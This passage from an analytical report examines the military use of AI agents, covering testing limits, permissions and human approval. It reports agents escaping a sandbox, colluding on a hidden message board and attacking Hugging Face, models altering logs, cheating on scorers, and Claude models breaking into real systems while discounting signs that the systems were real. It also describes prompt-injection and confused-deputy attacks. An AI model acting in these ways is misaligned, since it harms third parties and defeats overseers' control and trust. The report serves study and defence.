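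This is a strong argument for telling the military about those weaknesses, but a weaker one for giving the maker a veto. An aircraft maker can publish a maximum speed, and a pilot may still decide to exceed it to escape a missile. The military knows what it would lose by doing without a tool, and the maker usually doesn't. But a warning helps only if the military heeds it, and a department pressing its staff to adopt AI quickly may be tempted to ignore it.

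Company limits can also fill a gap while the law catches up, as Amodei argued about surveillance. Hegseth objected that the president and the public would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, likewise said in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

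Anthropic could reply that declining to sell a service is different from commanding an army, since the Pentagon can choose another supplier. That reply is fair when good alternatives exist, but less so when staff have built months of work around one model or only one company can do the job. The democratic argument would be strongest if Congress had decided how the military may use AI, but so far Congress has left most of that to the Pentagon, so under an "any lawful use" clause officials often set the limits on their own use.

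The other main objection is that a refusal in combat can itself lead to deaths. A soldier who asks how to recognise a bomb may not have time to rephrase the question after a refusal. *ARMOR 2025* found few refusals but warned that they tend to cluster in high-consequence situations. An agent could also cause problems by stopping halfway through a task. If half the trucks had left and the convoy agent then declined to plan a route past the fighting, it could strand some of the drivers.

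This objection applies mainly to trained refusals. A ban in a contract doesn't make a model stop responding in the middle of a battle, and staff who know about the ban can plan around it unless they have to phone the supplier for an exception. Trained refusals are much less of a problem if the military can find out in advance what the model will refuse, because planners can then allow for it. An unexpected refusal may leave them no time to find another way. Compliance can also kill people, for example if a model selects targets that it can't reliably tell apart from civilians.

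Fudan University suggests that the US should set tiered rules, with advance review, logs of what the AI does and investigations afterwards, rather than leave the final word to companies or the military. These rules would address the complaint about unelected executives and would apply equally to every supplier, so no company would lose business by being the most cautious. They would still depend on companies to disclose what they know about their models' failures, which a company may be slower to do if it fears losing a contract.

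## Why test results do not settle how an agent will behave in the field

Amodei's main technical objection to lethal autonomous warfare was that Claude could not yet do it reliably. A better model might remove that objection, but someone would have to demonstrate that it was reliable enough. Tests can measure how often an agent succeeds on particular tasks under particular conditions. It is much harder to infer from those results how the agent will perform on a different task, months later, against an enemy trying to mislead it.

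### Errors over many steps

Suppose a job has n steps and all of them must succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the job succeeds with probability p^n. The table shows how quickly small error rates compound.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.98% | 99.8% | 99% | 96% |

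An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time fails about two in five of its 50-step jobs. To complete 99% of them, it needs about 99.98% accuracy per step, or roughly one error in 5,000 steps. The convoy agent makes only a dozen database queries, but at 99% accuracy per query it would still make at least one error about one time in nine.

Real agents depart from the formula because they correct some of their errors. If the convoy agent looks up a truck number that doesn't exist, the database returns an error message and the agent can try again. An agent that makes an error in 1% of its steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which raises its success rate over 50 steps from 61% to 95%.

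An agent can only repair errors it notices. If it misreads thirty trucks as thirteen, no error message appears. It then reserves too little fuel and too few drivers, and when it checks the plan, it finds no mismatch because those numbers are based on the wrong truck count. The later steps are therefore not independent of the first error.

Dependence between errors can raise the success rate, because the same number of errors may fall in fewer jobs and leave more jobs without any. But the failed jobs then contain several errors that support one another, which makes them harder for a person to spot. Testers therefore have to run whole jobs to find out how often an agent will finish one, because they can't work this out from its average accuracy per step.

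### What a time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, tests agents on whole jobs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its method. Skilled professionals first do most of the tasks, and METR uses the time they take as a measure of difficulty. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

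*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These results are evidence against the claim that agents can't do long jobs.

The 27-hour figure measures how long tasks take people. Agents usually finish a task several times faster, so the figure doesn't mean that an agent can run alone for 27 hours. It also doesn't mean that people can hand over every shorter task. METR (2026) warned in January that some tasks, where reliability is critical and checking is hard, need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating.

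An agent's horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, shrinks quickly as the required rate rises. On the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. If GPT-5 had failed at a constant rate per minute of task, its 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes. For a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success, a constant failure rate would imply 99% success on tasks of about 24 minutes. Even this is probably optimistic, given that GPT-5's 80% horizon was shorter than a constant rate would predict.

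Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. For GPT-5, assuming a constant failure rate gives an estimate of about two minutes, while extending the type of curve METR uses gives about half a minute. METR estimates that a real measurement would need around 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths. So many are needed because an agent that fails 1% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row. The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes, because a few broken ones would make even a perfect agent seem to fail.

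METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% horizon, so agents may become dependable on useful tasks fairly soon, but it is difficult to show that they have. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them would take people eight hours or more. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

Independent analysts trust the trend more than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the human times were treated and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times could raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are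 about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's time horizon averages an agent's performance over tasks that are mostly self-contained software problems a computer can mark. A commander considering an agent for strikes needs to know how often it will mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one in a particular area, against an enemy who is trying to fool it. An officer may need only seconds to tell whether a truck carries soldiers or farm workers, which makes this a very short task by METR's measure, but a long horizon in software doesn't show that an agent can do it.

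Officers misidentify targets too, so the agent doesn't have to be perfect. A fair test would give the same cases to the agent and to the people it would replace, and count serious errors separately from harmless ones. Otherwise, an agent that made fewer errors overall would score better even if it killed more civilians, which would make it a worse choice.

### Long successes and short failures

METR reports that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore does not mean that the agent has an even chance on every task of that length. For routine work, a headquarters can find out which jobs the agent does reliably and assign it those, but this helps much less with a job that nobody has tried.

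The type of task can matter far more than its length. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where an agent uses a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models perceived images poorly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of almost five hours on software, while the related Claude 4.5 Sonnet had one of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones have probably improved. But much military work involves maps, video and crowded displays, so success on long programming tasks is weak evidence of how well an agent will do that work.

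Newer agents still perform unevenly, even in the work their makers know best. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents. According to Udinmwen's account of it, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model).

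Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares companies' internal figures with the task horizons that METR's trend would predict. He calculates that, at 80% success, the predicted horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. His ratios are rough because he estimates the METR horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks. The companies may also give their agents unusually hard work. Still, METR has found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and tasks in a war are messier than those in a software company.

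Some of the weakest results come from tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Campaign planning is more like this task than like programming, because there is no correct answer to check a plan against and planners may wait weeks to learn whether it was any good.

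### Whether language models face a computational limit

Some critics think that certain failures are built into language models and that progress won't remove them. Vishal Sikka, the software executive who criticised Agent Network, bases his argument on the limited amount of computation a model does for each token, or fragment of text. That amount depends on the size of the model and the length of the text it reads, but not on how difficult the question is.

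Some questions need far more calculation than that. A driver with twenty deliveries can make them in about 2.4 billion billion different orders. A model that has to name the shortest route immediately can't compare them all or use any other lengthy method, but it may still give a route that looks sensible.

Sikka's argument is sound for a single token, but a model can produce thousands. When it writes out its working before answering, each token adds computation, and later steps can build on earlier ones. The limit on the whole answer therefore depends on how much working the operator allows. Longer working also creates more chances for error, so a model may have enough computing power to solve a problem and still get it wrong.

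The objection is also weaker when an agent can use tools. It can pass the twenty deliveries to an ordinary routing program, which uses a cleverer method than trying every order and can find the shortest route in seconds. Other problems grow so fast that no known program can solve large versions exactly in a reasonable time. Human planners face the same limit and settle for a good approximation.

The agent still has to recognise that it needs the program, describe the problem correctly and interpret the result. If it enters a closed bridge as open, the program can plan a route across it. For many military judgments, no suitable program exists. An officer deciding whether a group of armed men is a patrol or a wedding party usually lacks information rather than computing power.

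The limit is therefore a good reason to give agents proper tools and to distrust a model that does hard calculations from memory. But it gives little reason to expect agents to stay unreliable, and it does little to explain why they fail at short tasks that people find easy.

### What military testers take for granted

Richard and colleagues examined whether established test methods can justify confidence in agents that work in command and control. They screened 26 public documents, mostly from the US, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed a dozen specialists in fields such as military testing, procurement and AI evaluation.

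Richard and colleagues organise the problem as an assurance case: a claim that a system is acceptable, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. For the convoy agent, the claim might be that it plans safe routes, and the evidence might be 200 exercises without a lost truck. The argument would have to show that the exercises were enough like a war. They think the argument is the weak part for agents. The Pentagon could keep its promise to test Agent Network thoroughly and still have little reason to expect it to behave in the field as it did in the tests.

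They trace the difficulty to seven properties of agents, which can:

- keep memories from one session to the next
- change priorities without instructions
- connect to new tools and platforms after certification
- devise actions that nobody listed in advance
- choose their own sources of information
- behave differently in identical runs, as small variations build up from step to step
- coordinate with other agents and delegate work to them, often in ordinary language.

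These properties weaken eight assumptions behind the established methods. The examples in the table come from the study's own command scenarios.

| What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort possible behaviour into groups and test a sample of each | Moving a repair unit and moving the unit that screens an attack look like the same kind of action, but the second exposes the attackers |
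| They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses which sensors to query |
| The set of connected systems stays fixed | An ally joins the network with its own system and rules of engagement |
| Repeated tests sample the same process | Two staffs give the agent the same problem and get different plans |
| Results stay valid until somebody changes the system | The agent's memory changes its behaviour while the software stays the same |
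| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities, and testers can't tell whether it has adapted to events or misread the commander |
| The parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Supply, strike and intelligence agents each produce a sound plan, but assume different troop positions |
| An operator can supervise the system | The agent makes recommendations faster than an officer can review them |

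Engineers could restore some of these assumptions by erasing an agent's memory every night or fixing its list of tools. The agent would then be easier to test but less useful. For example, a navy that wants an agent to carry knowledge from one watch to the next couldn't erase its memory between them.

Human staffs have most of the same properties, and armies don't certify officers by testing alone. Superiors watch them for years, and officers differ enough that they may not share the same blind spots. Agents are more likely to share them because many may run on the same model. Richard and colleagues warn that systems built on one or two models can all fail for the same reason, and they suggest buying from several suppliers.

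### Testing an agent that chooses its sources

Suppose a naval agent maintains a task group's shared picture of who is where, and testers want to know how well it copes with radar jamming. They run the same exercise twice, first with clear radar and then with jamming. In the first run, the agent relies on ship radar and finds 18 of 20 vessels. In the second, it turns to allied reports and finds 12.

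The agent found six fewer vessels under jamming, but the jamming may not explain the whole drop. The agent responded to the jamming by changing its sources, and the allied reports may have been two hours old. With a better choice of sources, the agent might have found 16 vessels despite the jamming. The test measured the effects of the jamming and the change of sources together, so the testers don't know how the agent would do in an exercise where the allied reports were fresh.

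The agent also decides where the gaps in its picture are, so it may wrongly show a strait as empty and never send an aircraft to check. If testers score it on the share of its identified gaps that it fills, it could still get full marks. To catch such an error, they need an independent record of where every vessel was, which the organisers of an exercise have but a commander at war doesn't.

Richard and colleagues recommend logging every input's source, time and path to the agent. Testers could then estimate how much of the variation came from the test conditions and how much from the agent's choices, though they couldn't fully prove the cause. They could also record a run and replay it with the same sensor responses. A replay can help them reproduce a failure, but it has no response to a request the agent didn't make in the recorded run.

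### Claims that testers might support

Richard and colleagues conclude that a broad claim, such as that an agent is safe for command work, goes beyond the documented evidence. They instead propose ten narrower claims, some of which could be supported as the methods mature. Three concern what testers can specify in advance, three changes over time, and four groups of agents. The ten claims do not cover supervision by operators, because assessing it depends on studies of people.

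The first claim is that the agent can be trusted for a limited role in stated conditions. Developers of self-driving cars already define such limits by road type, speed and weather. An army could similarly approve the convoy agent for supply runs behind the front, on mapped roads, with a working connection. The method works less well for an army because an enemy can deliberately change the conditions to push the agent outside its approved limits. Somebody also has to notice when the front has moved and the approved road is no longer behind it.

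A second claim is that testers can recognise a bad plan even when the result looks good. An agent might deliver the fuel on time after sending the convoy through a minefield where no mines happened to explode, and a test that checks only the delivery would count this as a success. Testers can use another AI to review every step, but these AI judges can also make mistakes. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

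The third claim is that software checks the most consequential actions against fixed rules before they take effect. A checker can sit between the model and its tools and block any order that lacks a required approval, whatever the model outputs. This is probably the most useful of the ten claims for high-stakes work, because it doesn't require testers to predict everything the model might do. But the rule has to be precise enough for software to apply, such as "never send a convoy over a bridge marked closed," and even that check fails if the record is out of date. "Use proportionate force" is too vague, because it leaves out most of the information the software would need.

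To detect changes in an agent's behaviour over time, testers first measure how much its results normally vary when it repeats the same task with the same model, tools and starting memory. If later behaviour falls outside that range, they can try to trace the cause and correct it. Correction can be slow. An agent that has stored a false report about a bridge may also have passed it to other agents and used it in summaries, so deleting the original would not remove every copy.

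Groups of agents need tests of their own. Richard and colleagues want testers to establish that:

- confidence in each agent still holds for the group
- they can observe the messages that agents exchange
- they can trace an error to its origin
- they can detect behaviour that appears only when the agents work together.

One cited experiment combined two models that each complied with less than 3% of an attacker's harmful requests when attacked separately. By using both, the attacker got unsafe results 43% of the time. This shows why certifying each agent separately doesn't establish that the group is safe, although the experiment didn't involve a command system. Group results are also hard to interpret because they vary between runs. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were too small to distinguish from this variation.

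All this remains largely untested in military settings. Richard and colleagues relied on public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems they describe. They chose interviewees through personal contacts, and they inferred the eight weaknesses from how agents and test methods work, without running an experiment. The study therefore gives good reasons to doubt that old test results will carry over, but it can't show how often they don't. Many of the remedies come from recent papers and haven't been tried in command and control.

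Since an agent can change in service, Richard and colleagues also want test evidence to expire. An approval might lapse after a set period, when the agent joins a new network or when its behaviour leaves the normal range. Engineers could keep a frozen copy of the approved version, give it some of the inputs the deployed agent receives and compare the results. Expiry would fill a gap in the Pentagon's weapons directive, which requires a new review after substantial changes to a weapon but doesn't count an agent's accumulated memory as such a change. A named official would also need the authority to withdraw the agent, possibly in the middle of a campaign, when the staff who used to do its work may have moved to other jobs.

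## Excess permissions, attackers and agents that overstep

Tests can't show that an agent will always behave well, so an organisation also has to consider what the agent could do when it behaves badly. Suppose the convoy agent misreads thirty trucks as thirteen. An officer may still correct the number if the agent can only draft an order, but if it can write to the transport system, the depot will send out only thirteen trucks.

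A better model would make this mistake less often, but each mistake would do as much damage as before. Narrower permissions limit the damage. An agent that can reach only one depot can misdirect only that depot's trucks, while one with access to the whole army's transport system could misdirect thousands. Permissions can also be more dangerous in combination. An agent that can read secret files but can't send anything won't leak them by itself, but it could if it also had an email account.

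Permissions cap the damage an agent can do directly, as long as the software enforcing them works. They don't limit what a person does after believing the agent's advice.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber agency. The guidance, which the Australian Signals Directorate hosts, divides the risks into five kinds, and the examples in the table come from it.

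| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job requires | A calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings, not only its user's |
| Design and configuration | Developers connect the parts insecurely | A customer-service agent checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker can exploit an outdated approval |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
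| Structure | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | One agent makes up a result and others accept it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | Several agents update a record, and their separate logs don't show which one made the error |

The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this advice rules out agents in targeting and command, and it also seems to rule out the Army's agents on its live network.

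The National Security Agency, one of the co-authors, is part of the Pentagon, which launched Agent Network the following month. The launch doesn't formally contradict the guidance, which is general advice and binds nobody, and the Pentagon may believe that its own controls are good enough. The agencies also acknowledge that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence. They advise caution until security practices, tests and standards mature, but they don't say how to tell when that has happened.

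The most important safeguard in the guidance is least privilege, giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task. For the convoy agent, this could mean permission to move thirty named trucks from one depot until dawn. The agencies advise organisations to issue credentials that expire when the job is done, check the agent's authority again at every request, and prevent agents from changing their own permissions.

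The second safeguard is human approval before any action with serious consequences. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent could classify a dangerous action as routine. If the agent is unsure, it should stop and ask a person.

The third is reversibility. The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions so staff can undo an agent's actions, and judging each action by its likely impact and how easy it is to reverse.

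These measures take time and make agents less convenient, but the agencies put containing risk ahead of efficiency. They also suggest that organisations consider whether a repetitive, low-value process is needed before automating it.

### How an attacker inherits an agent's authority

The guidance's procurement example shows how several small lapses can combine. An organisation builds an agent to approve purchases and deal with suppliers. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when the agent starts work. Other agents gradually rely more on the procurement agent's output and stop checking it.

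An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, which nobody had protected carefully because it seemed harmless. The agent trusts the tool, so the attacker can send requests through it and use the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call an agent used this way a "confused deputy", a trusted program that somebody with less authority tricks into acting for them.

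The attack is harder to detect because the logs record the procurement agent approving a payment, which is its job. An investigator would have to find out why the agent approved it.

Least privilege could have limited the loss at several points. The organisation could have let the agent prepare contract changes but not make them, or capped the payments it could approve alone. It could also have reviewed the agent's access again once other agents began to depend on it. These measures don't require a more reliable model, and they would help even if the organisation never learned how the attacker got in.

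In an army, the minor tool might be a weather service that the convoy agent checks before choosing a route. Someone who controls that service shouldn't be able to move trucks, but if the agent follows instructions that come with the forecast, the attacker can do whatever the agent can do.

### Instructions planted by an enemy

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. An intelligence analyst who finds the words "send the reserves north" in a captured notebook knows they are not an order to follow, but a model has to infer this and sometimes gets it wrong.

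The planted text doesn't have to look hostile. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five visible questions and a sixth that software could read but a person looking at the page could not. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth question anyway. The result was harmless, but it shows that a stranger's document can change what an agent takes its task to be, even when a person checking the page would see no reason for the change.

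Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites where criminals had hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

A business can tell its AI agents to ignore unfamiliar websites, but a military intelligence agent may have to read intercepted messages, the contents of captured phones and social media posts from the war zone. An enemy can write any of this material to manipulate the agent. Keeping the agent on a classified network gives limited protection, because the material still has to be imported into that network.

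The damage again depends on permissions. If an officer checks the agent's draft against the map, an injected instruction to treat a road as closed might only spoil the draft. If the agent can issue orders, the same instruction could send a convoy down a road the enemy has chosen. An agent that can task drones might send them away from an area the enemy wants to cross. Even an agent that only compiles lists of possible targets could leave one out, and officers would be unlikely to notice.

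False reports can fool human planners too, but an enemy who finds wording that manipulates one agent may be able to use it on every agent that runs on the same model. The enemy can also keep trying. In a public competition in November 2026, listed in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, people attacked AI models about 5.7 million times and broke their safeguards in 2.8% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. Even at 0.3%, an attacker would have about a 95% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts if each attempt were independent. Attempts aren't quite independent, since only about a quarter of the 4,508 participants broke any safeguards, and the competition did not test military systems. Even so, a low success rate per attempt gives little protection against a state that can automate its attacks.

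Defences are improving. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that a safeguard for groups of agents, by James Peters-Gill and colleagues, stopped every attack in one set of tests. In a different set, agents using it had a task completion rate 3.2 percentage points lower than agents with individual safeguards. That is a small loss for the added security, but a real enemy would study the defence and look for attacks that the tests left out. An agent that never obeyed planted instructions could also still act on planted false information, such as a report that an unsafe bridge is safe.

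### Amazon's thirteen-hour outage

An agent with too much access can also do damage without any attacker. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused an Amazon outage the previous December. Engineers had let it change a live system, and the agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment that the system ran in.

Amazon blamed its staff instead of the AI. It said an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. It added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon said the outage affected only one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its mainland China regions. It later required a second person to review access to live systems.

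Amazon's account is plausible, but the permissions explain only why the agent could delete the environment, not why it chose to. An engineer with the same access could have done the same, but few would consider deletion a sensible way to fix a working service. Tighter access would have prevented this outage, while a better model might have avoided the bad choice. Amazon took the first approach, which was quicker and also protects against human mistakes.

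Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them as destructive actions and 121 as severe. The collectors haven't verified the reports, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. The collection therefore shows that many people believe an agent has caused them damage, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents do so.

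### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

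The trouble began when agents received impossible tasks, which the test's developers had included by mistake, and looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. They joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Much of the effort was unnecessary, because they had worked out how to produce passing answers within hours but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they got them.

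The agents first contacted one another through an internal service that they needed for ordinary work. OpenAI had given them very little access to it, but enough to leave messages. An organisation can therefore review every permission and still overlook what agents can do with one of them. The upper limit on damage also holds only if the barriers that enforce it work, and in this case the agents got past them.

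Some agents looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, and all the alterations appeared to be tests. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, since their target was the automatic scorer. That is somewhat reassuring, but an officer investigating a strike would need an accurate record whatever the agent's motive. This is a good reason to follow the Five Eyes advice and keep agents from writing to their own logs.

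The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that most of the activity came from a research prototype the company never intended to release. A model the Pentagon uses may therefore not behave the same way. However, Greenblatt attributes about 5% of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

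### Claude and the simulation that was real

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and published a longer analysis.

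In all four cases, a Claude model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional target's computers. Its instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and connected to the internet. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
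| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation |
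| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Misread the evidence at first, then concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had apparently believed its instructions. That was a reasonable first interpretation, since people may also ignore signs that what they have been told about a situation is false.

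By September Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when the company showed them the same computer outputs without the history of the task. When the company reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Correct instructions might have prevented the incidents, but Mythos 5's mistaken belief doesn't fully explain its behaviour.

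The research model's decision to stop is only limited reassurance, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns. However, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

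An agent can also overstep when it has been given internet access on purpose, not only when a network is wrongly configured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August in which testers had given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

These findings matter to armed forces because soldiers often prepare for operations with simulations, and may use the same software for both the simulation and the operation. The Army's cyber agents learn in a sandbox before they work on the live network. An agent that discounts signs that a situation is real might treat a real strike as an exercise, and an enemy might try to deceive it into doing so. The agent's written reasoning may not help a supervisor catch the mistake. One of the monitoring systems that Anthropic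 tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as unreal. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

### What cheating rates can show

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published figures on how often agents cheat. It counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached its goal in a way that defeated the purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). For example, one agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

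Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The table combines results from its tracker with those in InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
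| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between models are large enough to matter to a buyer, and a company's name is a poor guide to how its models score, since Google's range from 8.0% to 62.8%. GenAI.mil offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, so depending on which versions it offers, Pentagon staff could be building agents on models from both ends of the table.

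Even the lowest cheating rate, 0.8% of tasks, would be a problem at scale, although everyday work may offer fewer incentives to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. A convoy agent, for example, could make its record look good by marking fuel as delivered before the trucks arrived, even if a brigade was running out.

Britain's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all its capability tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model that reaches its goal by unauthorised means may do harm, especially where the stakes are high. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from the institute's cybersecurity tests, including 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks differed from Gray Swan's, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. When users challenged the models, they admitted less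 than half the time that the rule-breaking was wrong, according to CyberScoop. It also reports that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, which suggests developers can reduce cheating through training without making models less useful.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the view that a model that cheats when little is at stake will cause more serious trouble when the stakes are higher. This is a sensible reason to reject the worst models, but good behavior on low-stakes tasks doesn't show that a model is safe for high-stakes ones. A model that behaves well with shared storage may never have faced a task like choosing targets under fire. It may also behave better when it detects a test, as the Five Eyes agencies warn. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests didn't reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave, partly because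 none of them combined mixed signs of whether the situation was real with a task that had no legitimate solution. An agent used in war is likely to face both conditions.

Agents that rarely cheat alone may cheat more often in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. If a headquarters catches one agent falsifying delivery records, it may have to check the other agents that read those records and remove the example from their shared files.

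## Whether human approval works as a check

Armed forces rely on human approval to stop a machine's mistake before it kills anyone. The Pentagon's promise about Agent Network, the Five Eyes guidance and Maven's strike procedure all depend on it. But a log entry that an officer approved a strike doesn't show whether the officer could have noticed that the target was wrong.

### What the person needs

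A person who approves an agent's work needs enough time, a source of information other than the agent, the competence to judge the work, and real freedom to refuse. If one of these is missing, the log can still look the same, as it could with the convoy agent.

| What the officer needs | How an approval can lack it |
|---|---|
| Time | Fifty orders arrive at two in the morning, and the officer has ten minutes to clear them |
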